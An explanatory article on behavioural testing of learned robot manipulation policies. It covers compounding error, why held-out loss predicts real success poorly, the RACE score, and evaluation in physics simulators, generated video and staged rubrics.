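# Behavioural testing of learned robot policies during development

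## What a learned robot policy is, and what it means to test its behaviour

A learned manipulation policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and the positions of a robot arm's joints, and outputs the arm's next movements. The network learns skills such as closing the gripper around a cup from recorded examples or from trial and error, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. These skills are stored as numerical weights that nobody can read like a program, so a developer has to run the policy to find out what it will do. Behavioural testing means running the policy repeatedly in chosen situations while it is still in training, and using the failures to find out what is wrong with the task specification or the training data.

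### How a policy is made

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a low-cost robot arm, the SO-101, has to pick up a green felt ball from a table that also holds two red ones, and drop it in a basket. One camera faces the table, another is mounted on the gripper, and both record 30 frames a second.

The policy is trained on a set of demonstrations. In each one, a person moved a second "leader" arm, the working arm copied the motion, and a computer stored the images, the joint positions and the commanded movements. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations with the balls in varying places. They last 17 seconds on average, or 514 frames. Training a policy to reproduce the recorded actions is known as behaviour cloning. For every frame, the policy is trained to predict what the person did next from the two images and the joint positions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning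 Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a search for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and the action a that the demonstrator took. This is the policy under which the person's actions were most probable.

Training changes the network's weights a little at each step. Cowling's runs of ACT, a policy trained from scratch, took 100,000 steps, and the software saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 10,000 steps. Any checkpoint can control the arm. Two of the other policies in the study, SmolVLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models (VLAs). They build on a network already trained on images and text, and they take a written instruction along with the camera images.

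The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries things out and a reward signal marks the attempts that went well. For the ball task, the reward might be one point whenever the green ball lands in the basket, but an arm that starts out moving at random would almost never earn it. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) notes that developers commonly run this kind of learning in simulation first, to get enough attempts. *LeRobot* (2026), the paper on the open-source library that Cowling used, calls imitation a pragmatic alternative because it avoids the need to design a reward and much of the risk of letting a robot explore. Developers can also combine the two methods. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that improved on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry through its own attempts, reward feedback and human interventions.

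Regardless of how the policy was produced, the developer tests it in a rollout. The developer loads a checkpoint, places the balls, and lets the policy control the arm until the ball is in the basket, the attempt has clearly failed, or time runs out.

### The closed loop and compounding error

During a rollout the policy runs in a closed loop, meaning its actions determine what the cameras show next. During training by behaviour cloning, every image comes from a run that a person steered, so the policy's actions don't affect what it sees.

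Suppose the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left on its way to the green ball. The wrist camera now shows the ball further to the right than it appeared at that stage of any demonstration, so the policy's next prediction is a little worse and the drift grows, a process called compounding error. The jaws miss the ball and close on bare table. The camera then shows an empty, closed gripper beside a ball. The operator may never have recorded that situation, so the policy may have no example of how to recover.

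*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic worst-case bound on how errors accumulate. A policy that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's observations can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, when it runs for T steps on its own. A typical ball demonstration lasts 514 steps, so a policy that errs on one step in a thousand would average about half a mistake per run on the demonstrator's images, while the bound allows 264 in the closed loop. Ross and colleagues point out that problems with this quadratic growth do exist. For continuous actions, such as joint angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert and the physics are smooth and stable.

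Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to reduce compounding error. The current policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reaches, and the next policy trains on the enlarged dataset. Most current policies output actions in chunks. In Cowling's set-up, ACT executes 100 movements, or about 3.3 seconds' worth, before new images affect its actions. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking also reduces compounding error, but apparently not because the policy makes fewer decisions. In many settings, a policy that chose each action separately, from an observation several steps old, did just as well. Developers still have to observe in rollouts how far errors build up on a particular task.

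### What a behavioural test consists of

A behavioural test of a policy has a defined starting situation, a pass criterion, and one or more rollouts. The starting situation, or initial condition, is the arrangement of arm, objects, cameras and lighting. The pass criterion is the rule for judging whether the policy passed a rollout. In Cowling's study, the green ball had to be in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at that point counted as a failure. Because outcomes vary between rollouts, the result is usually a count, such as seven passes in ten rollouts.

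Cowling used ten fixed placements of the balls, and each could serve as one such test. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a follow-up on the same arm, broke the results down by placement, showing a difference that one overall success rate would hide. Across all the policies in that analysis, rollouts succeeded 45% of the time from the easiest placement and 22% of the time from the hardest, where the green ball lay partly outside the front camera's view.

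Developers run other checks on the same policy, and the word "test" gets attached to most of them.

| Check | Example on the ball task | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the program code | Load a checkpoint, feed in two images and six joint positions, and confirm that 100 sets of six joint targets come out | The software is broken |
| Held-out loss | Compare the policy's predictions with the operator's actions in 25 demonstrations kept out of training | The policy imitates unseen demonstrations poorly |
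| Behavioural test | Put the green ball at the near edge of the view, run ten rollouts, and count those that end with it in the basket within 30 seconds | The policy cannot be relied on in this situation |
| End-point benchmark | Run several finished policies on the same ten placements and compare their totals | This policy does worse than another |
| Runtime monitor | While the arm is in use, stop it if the jaws have closed twice without the ball between them | This run is probably going wrong |

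An untrained network can pass the code test. Held-out loss depends on what the network has learned, but computing it doesn't involve moving the arm, and Cowling found that it predicted success on the robot poorly.

A benchmark and a set of behavioural tests can consist of the same rollouts and differ only in how developers use them. Cowling ran the last checkpoint of each training run and used the totals to compare policies. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts and the better-tuned version of π0.5 in 30. A developer using the ten placements as behavioural tests would also run them on earlier checkpoints, see which placements failed, and use those failures to decide what to change. A blog post on jeremyjordan.me makes the same distinction for machine learning in general. Evaluation summarises performance in a metric, while testing checks for particular behaviours, and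 a model can improve on the metric while getting worse on a subset that matters.

A runtime monitor works while the robot is in use and must judge correctly straight away. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation study of such monitors for vision-language-action models (VLAs). In that study, even a monitor that detected every failure instantly would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than about 2% to 3% of cases, because each one triggers a needless reset. A real monitor with a false-alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than no intervention.

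### From software to language models to a kitchen game

Behavioural testing of robot policies comes from software engineering. In test-first development, a programmer writes a test before the code, sees it fail, and then writes code until it passes. When programmers fix a bug, they usually add a test that reproduces it, and they keep this regression test so that later versions don't reintroduce the bug. Behavioural, or black-box, testing checks only a system's inputs and outputs. This suits a neural network because examining its internals reveals little about how it will behave.

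In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied behavioural testing to language models with a method called CheckList. Models were usually judged by their accuracy on held-out text, but such text tends to contain the same biases as the training data, and a single figure does not show where a model fails. With CheckList, the developer lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the output, and changes that should push the output in a known direction. (Exchanging the two red balls in the ball task would be a test of the second kind.) BERT recognised duplicate questions with 91.1% accuracy on the standard data, but it failed on 98% of test pairs such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it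 is unhealthy to eat after 10pm. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests for agents that act over time, whereas the language model tests above end after one answer. The agents play a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and serve the soup for points. One cook is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and the other stands in for a human player. Each test sets up a situation in which the right behaviour is obvious to a person and gives the agent limited time to show it. In one, the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent has to deliver the soup alone. Knott and colleagues made several variants of each situation with small changes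 in position, because a learned agent's behaviour can change with details that shouldn't matter, and they scored the tests over 50 rollouts.

They then compared these scores with the usual measure, the average reward an agent earned with 20 simulated partners. When training episodes began from situations recorded in games between humans, test scores rose while average reward stayed flat or fell, so a developer who watched only the average would have discarded the change. Switching the training partner from a clone of human players to a hand-designed planner barely changed average reward but could improve the scores on unusual kitchen states.

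The two measures can disagree because an average weights each situation by how often it comes up in ordinary play, and a stray plate on the counter or a frozen partner seldom comes up. Knott and colleagues also suspect that an agent that has found one good routine has no incentive to explore further, so it fails when a partner's unexpected move puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Training with a varied group of cloned human partners did raise both measures. A test suite contains only the situations its designers thought of, so even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. The best trained agent stayed below 65%, whereas the hand-designed planner scored between 75% and 95% depending on the category, which is decent evidence that the tests were fair.

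### What changes when the tested thing is physical and learned

The Overcooked rollouts took place in a simulated kitchen that a computer can reset instantly, but a real table with three felt balls on it is harder to reset. Li and colleagues, whose survey mainly concerns programs that language models write for robots, describe what robot testers have to supply and software testers can often take for granted, including an explicit criterion of success, a way to reset the scene and an account of how results vary.

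Outcomes often change when the same test is repeated, because small differences in starting position, contact and sensor noise can decide whether a grasp holds. Cowling repeated twelve tests, each of one checkpoint on the same ten placements, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed. About 44 would have changed if every rollout had been an independent draw at the checkpoint's average success rate. A single pass or fail at one placement therefore carries little information. Li and colleagues point out that repeating a test in a deterministic simulator with a fixed random seed gives no further evidence of reliability, because the identical result is not a new sample.

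Testing also takes time. Cowling's protocol allowed 30 seconds for a rollout and 20 for the operator to put the balls back, so one pass through the ten placements takes up to about eight minutes. Training ACT, SmolVLA and a third policy produced 700 checkpoints in total, and running every one on all ten placements would have taken up to 97 hours. Failures can also do harm. Of Cowling's 1,340 rollouts, 48 ended with the arm hitting the basket, the table or a camera. The reset can also distort a test. Li and colleagues warn that a procedure that restores only convenient states removes those in which testing matters most.

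The last difference, which comes from the learning, is that failures are harder to trace to a cause. When an ordinary program crashes, its trace identifies the call that failed, and robot programs can produce something similar. Li and colleagues describe one in which a navigation target within about 20 centimetres of a table edge triggered collision avoidance. The trace identified the call, and the repair was a routine that tries several angles of approach. A learned policy outputs joint targets without a comparable sequence of named operations. If the gripper closes beside the green ball, the recording shows the miss but not its cause. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, observe that a missed grasp could come from an outdated estimate of the object's position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement. The developer needs further evidence to tell such explanations apart, for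 instance by changing one condition at a time and running the policy again. The repair then usually goes into the demonstrations or the task specification, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite.

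## Whether cheaper measurements can replace running the robot

Because rollouts are slow and risky, developers would like to judge a checkpoint without moving the arm. The usual candidate is held-out loss, which can be calculated automatically for every checkpoint. In most of machine learning, developers use it to choose a checkpoint and to decide when to stop training. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) notes that ACT's developers did the same with robots, running only the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss.

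Replacing robot runs would save a lot of time. Cowling needed about three minutes of computing to score an ACT checkpoint on 25 held-out demonstrations. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the human work behind one evaluation of OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, at 100 hours for 2,500 rollouts.

Skipping rollouts makes sense if a policy that predicts the demonstrator's actions more accurately also succeeds more often, and if the situations in the held-out demonstrations resemble those the policy reaches by itself. A photo classifier nearly meets both conditions because an error on one photo doesn't affect the next, whereas a robot policy's errors compound. To find out how much this matters, researchers have run many checkpoints and compared their success rates with their losses on held-out demonstrations.

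### Choosing a checkpoint by its loss

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) were able to run every checkpoint because most of their tasks were in simulation. They ran each one 50 times and compared the most successful checkpoint with the one that had the lowest held-out loss. Depending on the task, the lowest-loss checkpoint's success rate was 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's. The last checkpoint's success rate was also lower by an amount in that range.

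Holding out more demonstrations did not help. With 30% of the data held out, a policy that had to fit a square nut over a rod succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts at its best checkpoint and in 2.7% at the checkpoint with the lowest loss. For a pair of arms that had to fetch a hammer and hand it over, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. Picking the best of many noisy results slightly inflates the top score, but that cannot explain a gap of 78 percentage points. The loss typically reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300 of a 2,000-epoch run, and the success rate peaked much later. In many runs, both kept rising in between.

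Hugging Face found the same pattern with newer policies, again in simulation. One of them was Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Its task was to push a T-shaped block into position. Between 20,000 and 50,000 training steps, its success rate rose from 40% to about 63%, while its held-out loss more than doubled. By 90,000 steps, the loss had fallen partway back and the success rate had dropped to about 51%. Of these three checkpoints, the one with the lowest loss also had the lowest success rate.

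ACT, tested on passing a cube from one arm to the other, behaved differently. Its success rate rose from 53% to 62% between 30,000 and 100,000 steps, while its loss fell by only 2%. The loss moved in the right direction, but by too little to guide a decision.

### Four policy families on a real arm

Cowling measured the relationship on a physical robot, using the ball task and four policy families: ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. Each family learned from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, usually in several training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The study compares the held-out scores of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 rollouts.

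The four families have different training objectives, so their losses are not on a common scale. Cowling therefore also computed an action error. The policy receives a frame from a held-out demonstration and outputs the actions it would execute before looking again, and the error is the average absolute difference from what the person did:

MAE = (1 / NHJ) Σ |â − a|

Here N is the number of frames, H the number of steps the policy executes at a time, J the number of joints (six), â the predicted action and a the demonstrated one.

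Within every family, checkpoints with a lower action error tended to succeed more often. That alone proves little, because extra demonstrations both lower the error and raise the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if the error contained no information beyond the number of demonstrations. To measure this effect, Cowling simulated 5,000 sets of results in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on how many demonstrations it was trained on. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 (lower error always goes with higher success) to +1 (lower error always goes with lower success).

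| Policy | Action error and success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | Among checkpoints with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle frames removed | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
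| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

Every observed correlation lies within the range that the number of demonstrations alone would produce. The action error correlates with the logarithm of that number at −0.95 or stronger in every family, so measuring it is almost the same as counting demonstrations. The ball positions make the reason fairly clear. As the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 200, the distance from the typical held-out ball to the nearest ball in the training data fell from 19 millimetres to 5.

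The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten rollouts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. Many of the differences between runs on the same data were no larger than chance would produce, so no measurement could have predicted them.

Action error was a worse guide to success when comparing policies from different families. At 200 demonstrations, error and success had a rank correlation of +0.90, so the policies that imitated held-out demonstrations most closely tended to do worst on the robot. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The correlation is based on only five entries, one for each row of the table. If error and success were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would still occur about one time in twelve. The errors are also not directly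 comparable, because errors grow with distance into the future, and ACT's error covers 100 steps while Diffusion Policy's covers 24.

SmolVLA and π0.5 avoid that problem because both execute 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its rest position. Recordings of a person doing the task cannot contain this failure. Once the arm had started moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

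Leaving out the rollouts that never started also changed the correlation between action error and success within the SmolVLA family. Action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success among the remaining rollouts, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. The number of demonstrations may account for part of the −0.81, since that correlation was also calculated across small and large datasets. Even so, the result is consistent with held-out error being informative about the parts of a task that demonstrations cover. A developer still has to run the robot to learn whether the policy's failures fall within those parts.

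### Why a diffusion policy's loss can rise while its actions improve

Diffusion Policy adds random noise to chunks of demonstrated actions and trains a network to predict the noise so that the policy can remove it. The loss averages the network's prediction error over every noise level, from slight to almost total. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a clean chunk of actions is left. Only this final chunk moves the arm, and it is the only one that action error measures.

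After long training on a fixed set of demonstrations, the network tends to pull any noisy input towards actions in the training data. Suppose those data contain reaches to two ball positions 10 millimetres apart, and a held-out demonstration reaches for a ball halfway between them. Given a noisy copy of the held-out reach, the network pulls it towards one of the two training reaches. The loss increases with the strength of this pull, but the finished action is 5 millimetres from the right one, which may be close enough to grasp the ball.

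Cowling scored 700 intermediate checkpoints and found this divergence throughout. During training on full recordings, Diffusion Policy's held-out loss rose to 3.5 to 5.1 times its value at the first checkpoint, while its action error stayed level when there were few demonstrations and fell by as much as 29% when there were many. SmolVLA, which trains in a similar way, showed a smaller version of the same effect. A developer who stopped at the lowest held-out loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

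This explanation fits Hugging Face's result for Diffusion Policy. Mandlekar and colleagues used policies with no denoising step, so the explanation does not cover their result, which they attribute to a mismatch between what training optimises and what counts as success.

Training loss is a poor guide to how much data a policy needs. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly and then fail on the robot, and for ACT, higher training loss correlated with higher success (+0.86).

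Cowling still finds two uses for held-out action error. It can reveal a broken run, such as one trained on the wrong list of demonstrations, and it can indicate when further training has stopped helping. The second use is less certain. The rollouts covered only the last checkpoint of each run, so they could not show whether success levelled off when the error did, and in Hugging Face's simulation ACT kept improving after its loss had flattened.

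### A score that ignores harmless deviations

In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) tried to improve held-out error as a measure instead of abandoning it. They object that averaging treats all deviations alike, even though a one-centimetre error that is harmless in free space ruins a grasp. Averaging also gives full weight to every frame after a serious mistake, when the policy would no longer be in the situation the recording shows.

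RACE scores a policy on a set of successful runs that it did not train on, and the calculation has four steps.

1. Set a threshold for each frame. The software finds the recorded frames that most resemble it in images and joint positions, and measures how much the actions taken there differ from one another. A chosen quantile of those differences becomes the threshold η. It is tight where the successful runs agree, as they do at a grasp, and loose where they vary.
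2. Score the policy's prediction at that frame. If δ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded actions, the score is exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0)). Any deviation within the threshold scores 1, and larger ones score progressively less. RACE does this separately for groups such as translation and rotation, and combines the results so that the worst group counts most.
3. Multiply the scores together from the start of the run up to each frame. One bad score lowers this running product for the rest of the run.
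4. Average the running product over the run, and then over all the runs.

A made-up case on the ball task shows how this can reverse the choice between two policies. Policy A copies the demonstrator to within 2 millimetres, except that it closes the gripper 15 millimetres from where it should. Policy B is off by 10 millimetres on the way to the ball and to the basket, but accurate at the grasp. To keep the sums short, the table uses five frames and a single group of actions.

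| Moment | Threshold | A: deviation | A: score | A: running product | B: deviation | B: running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early approach | 20 mm | 2 mm | 1 | 1 | 10 mm | 1 |
| Late approach | 20 mm | 2 mm | 1 | 1 | 10 mm | 1 |
| Grasp | 5 mm | 15 mm | 0.14 | 0.14 | 4 mm | 1 |
| Carry | 20 mm | 2 mm | 1 | 0.14 | 10 mm | 1 |
| Release | 20 mm | 2 mm | 1 | 0.14 | 10 mm | 1 |
| Average | | 4.6 mm | 0.83 | 0.48 | 8.8 mm | 1 |

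A has the lower mean error, at 4.6 millimetres against B's 8.8, but it misses the ball. RACE gives A 0.48 and B 1. The thresholds alone would have put B ahead here, with A at 0.83. The running product widens the gap because it gives little credit for A's accurate carry and release after the miss.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's true success rate in 200 rollouts. The table shows how well each score, computed on ten held-out demonstrations, recovered the true ranking, with 95% intervals in brackets.

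| | RACE | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with success | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.92) | 0.52 (0.01 to 0.93) |
| Best checkpoint ranked first | 44% (23% to 65%) | 31% (12% to 53%) |
| Best checkpoint among the top three | 75% (59% to 90%) | 59% (33% to 82%) |
| Best checkpoint among the top five | 95% (88% to 100%) | 75% (49% to 97%) |
| Success given up by taking the top-ranked checkpoint, as a share of the gap between best and worst | 8% (4% to 14%) | 24% (3% to 50%) |

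The intervals overlap in every row, so the size of RACE's advantage on ordinary demonstrations is uncertain. The advantage is much clearer when the reference runs come from another policy with noise added to its actions. RACE's correlation was then 0.78 (0.68 to 0.86), compared with −0.47 (−0.68 to −0.15) for held-out loss.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the method more directly by disturbing one trained policy's actions in two ways that changed the mean squared error by the same amount, about 2.5%. Small disturbances spread over the whole task lowered success by 4 percentage points and RACE's score by 1.4%. Larger disturbances as the robot aligned a lid with its box lowered success by 40 percentage points and RACE's score by 53%.

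The researchers ran 1,800 rollouts on a real Franka arm to rank ten checkpoints on each of six tasks. Held-out loss ranked a diffusion policy's checkpoints in roughly the reverse of their real order, and ranked those of a fine-tuned π0.5 moderately well. RACE agreed better with the real results for both policies. For example, its correlation with them was 0.83 on picking up and placing an apple.

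These results depend partly on tuning. The strongest figures come from settings chosen separately for each task, and in simulation, using one setting for all tasks lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. Even with tuning, variation among successful runs is only a stand-in for what a policy can recover from, and it provides no information about situations the policy gets into that the successful runs never reached. Kim and colleagues present RACE as a way to shortlist checkpoints for testing on the robot, and the top-five figure supports that use, but the score is not a success rate, so 0.48 doesn't mean that the policy will succeed 48% of the time.

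### Running the policy in a physics simulator

A simulator runs the policy in a closed loop, so errors can compound and a tester will see if the arm never starts moving. The open question is whether the simulation resembles the real world closely enough for the results to carry over.

Some developers already rely on simulation for most of their testing. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's VLA of that name, over 90% of the evaluation episodes during the model's development took place in MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator. The developers were comparing many variants of the network and its training on three kinds of robot. They adjusted the look and physics of the simulated scenes to match real ones, then compared pairs of policies in both. Across a range of tasks, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the robot.

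That supports using the simulator to choose between two versions of a policy, which is what the team needed. But *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives no overall coefficient, so it is hard to tell how small a difference the simulator can detect. The team still considered real-world evaluation necessary to determine a model's quality. For the comparisons in the report, it ran the competing models on real robots, alternating between them on the same work cell so that changes in the room would affect them equally.

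Building a faithful simulation also requires modelling every object, and soft objects and liquids are difficult to simulate. Matching simulated images to real camera views can take experts months, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), in which the same company tried a different approach.

### Running the policy in generated video

A learned world model replaces the physics engine with a video generator. It takes the current camera images and the policy's chosen actions and generates the images that the cameras would show next. The policy chooses its next actions based on those images, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the policy succeeded.

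Researchers usually report two measures of agreement with real robots. Pearson's r measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how costly the ranking errors are. For each policy i, it finds the policies j that the evaluator puts in the wrong order relative to i, takes the largest real difference in success among them, and averages over all n policies:

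MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the evaluator predicts 70%, 40% and 45%. It has swapped the last two, whose real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. An evaluator can have a high correlation and still swap policies whose real success rates are far apart. On the apple task, for example, RACE had a rank correlation of 0.83 but an MMRV of 0.23.

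Neither r nor MMRV measures whether the predicted success rates are accurate in absolute terms. An evaluator that halved every success rate would still score perfectly on both. This may not matter to a developer comparing two checkpoints, but one who wants to know whether a policy passes a test eight times in ten needs the predicted rate itself to be accurate.

#### The Veo evaluator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* used Google's Veo 2 video generator, fine-tuned on robot recordings, to test eight policy checkpoints on five two-armed tasks. The paper compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the generator ranked the checkpoints accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

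The team then used an image editor to change the starting scene, adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and built the same scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the generated rollouts ranked the changes in nearly the right order of difficulty, with an r of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The 0.86 is imprecise because it is based on only four kinds of change. The policies were hardest to compare on unfamiliar objects, because all of them did badly there.

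The videos also gave some idea of why a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest policy headed for a more familiar banana. Other videos showed scenes too risky to set up casually on a real table, such as the robot closing a laptop with scissors on it. The team later reproduced that behaviour with props.

The generator failed most often where objects touch, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Episodes lasted only eight seconds, about half as long as an average demonstration of the ball task.

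#### SC3-Eval and the limits of familiar tasks

In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) started each generated rollout from the same scene as a real one and asked people to judge both without knowing which was which. Their generator was trained on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils into one bin and rubbish into another. They used it to evaluate seven checkpoints of π0.5, four on the same task and three on a version with the bins swapped, which was absent from the generator's training data.

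To limit drift, the generator estimates from its own video which actions the arm appears to have made, compares them with the actions the policy commanded, and ends the rollout if the two differ too much. Without this check, the overall r fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

On the familiar task, r was 0.984 and the MMRV was 0.022. On the reversed task, r fell to 0.870 and the MMRV rose to 0.171, so the evaluator was misordering results that really differed by 17 points on average. The objects, the table and the kinds of movement were the same, so a new rule about what goes where was enough to make the rankings much less reliable.

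Even the high correlations can be misleading, because they treat each combination of checkpoint and criterion as a separate point. The judges scored each rollout on following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them. One checkpoint followed instructions 95% of the time, but lifted objects only 61% of the time and placed them 13%. An evaluator can get much of its correlation by scoring placing lower than following instructions, even if it isn't good at telling one checkpoint from another.

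Tseng and colleagues also compared the closed-loop results with replays, in which the generator receives the actions that a policy took on the real robot. On the reversed task, replays gave an r of 0.962, compared with 0.870 in closed loop. This difference affects how to interpret *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which reports one of the strongest results so far, an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies over 540 evaluations. Its world model receives each policy's complete action sequence at the start, so the policy never has to react to the generated images. If the actions come from a real rollout, the evaluation still requires running the robot.

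Speed is another constraint. Tseng and colleagues needed 2.3 seconds on a high-end processor to generate each chunk of video, of which the policy used 1.6 seconds' worth, so a 20-second rollout takes about half a minute. They consider this too slow for routine checkpoint selection, since physics simulators run faster than real time. But it is no slower than the physical ball task, where a rollout and its reset take up to 50 seconds. Generated rollouts also need no manual reset and can run on several processors at once.

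#### What makes a world model a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues studied which properties of a world model matter for this job. They built a benchmark of eight kinds of task from real recordings and drew on entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. They analysed 324,000 generated segments. Each complete episode has 20 to 30 segments, so this amounts to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes.

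Three people scored each episode from 0 to 3. A rollout with the same outcome as the real one scored 3 if the video was also faithful and 2 if it was flawed. A rollout with the wrong outcome scored 1 if the video looked coherent and 0 if it was incoherent. The best evaluators were the models whose video kept following the commanded actions over a long episode. Realistic images alone did not make a model a good evaluator. The team's own model, GigaWorld-1, beat strong competitors by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement with real outcomes.

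Later results suggest that a world model's agreement with reality depends heavily on the set-up. Ctrl-World, an earlier model, reached an r of 0.871 on the familiar table-clearing task. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success for 12 combinations of policy and task, and there Ctrl-World reached 0.33, while the paper's new model reached 0.95. A developer who adopts a world model because of its published correlation would have to measure that correlation again on their own robot.

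Some world models also overestimate success most where real success is lowest, and those are the situations a developer most needs to find. Before ProWorld's developers added recordings of failures to its training data, its predictions followed the line y = 0.76x + 18.41, where x is the real success rate and y the predicted one, both in percentage points. A policy that never succeeded in reality would get a predicted success rate of about 18%, even though predicted and real rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.93). Adding the failures reduced that offset to about 11 points. *DreamTrue* (2026), which used a physics simulator as its reference, traces a similar bias in other world models to failed grasps, where the gripper misses but the generated video shows the task being completed. Veo's errors ran in the opposite direction, so no single correction would suit every evaluator. However, statistical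 methods can use a small number of real trials to adjust a large number of simulated ones.

A world model can also predict the right success rate while getting the failures wrong. If a policy drops the ball over the basket in three rollouts out of ten, and the generated video shows it missing the ball in three out of ten, the totals agree, but a developer who relied on the video would collect demonstrations of the wrong movement. Tseng and colleagues checked for this by sorting failures into instruction, lifting and placing errors, and their evaluator matched the real category more often than three competing models did. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares how often each type of failure occurs and at which stage of the task. It also checks whether the world model reproduces drops in a policy's success rate that occur in a reference simulator between pairs of similar starting conditions. Developers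 use such contrasts to trace a failure to its cause.

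## What counts as passing a test

Rollouts on a robot, in a simulator or in generated video all need a person or an automated judge to decide whether the policy passed. The simplest criterion is a yes-or-no question about the end of the run, such as whether the green ball is in the basket after 30 seconds. Anyone can apply it, and it measures the outcome the developer cares about most. But it doesn't distinguish an arm that never moved from one that dropped the ball on the basket's rim, or a clean success from one in which the arm scraped the table.

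### Questions about each stage

A rubric adds a yes-or-no question for each stage of the task. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend writing the rubric before the evaluation starts and having someone other than its writer do the scoring, which makes vague wording easier to spot. Three of these researchers once watched the same run and disagreed about whether it had succeeded.

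In one task, two robot arms serve a pancake. Each arm picks up a spatula, the right arm flips the pancake, and the left arm lifts it onto a plate. An evaluator filled in the rubric for three policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arm picked up its spatula | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Robot flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Robot picked up the pancake | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
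| Whole task succeeded | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Robot collided with something | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time, and 18 of its 19 failures came at the lift. When it did lift the pancake, it usually served it. Its overall success rate of 17% makes it look worthless, but a developer who saw the results for each step would start by working on the demonstrations of the lift and leave the rest of the task alone.

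Stage questions are just as useful when two policies have nearly equal totals. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also compared two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the second in 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures happened at the grasp. The second policy picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

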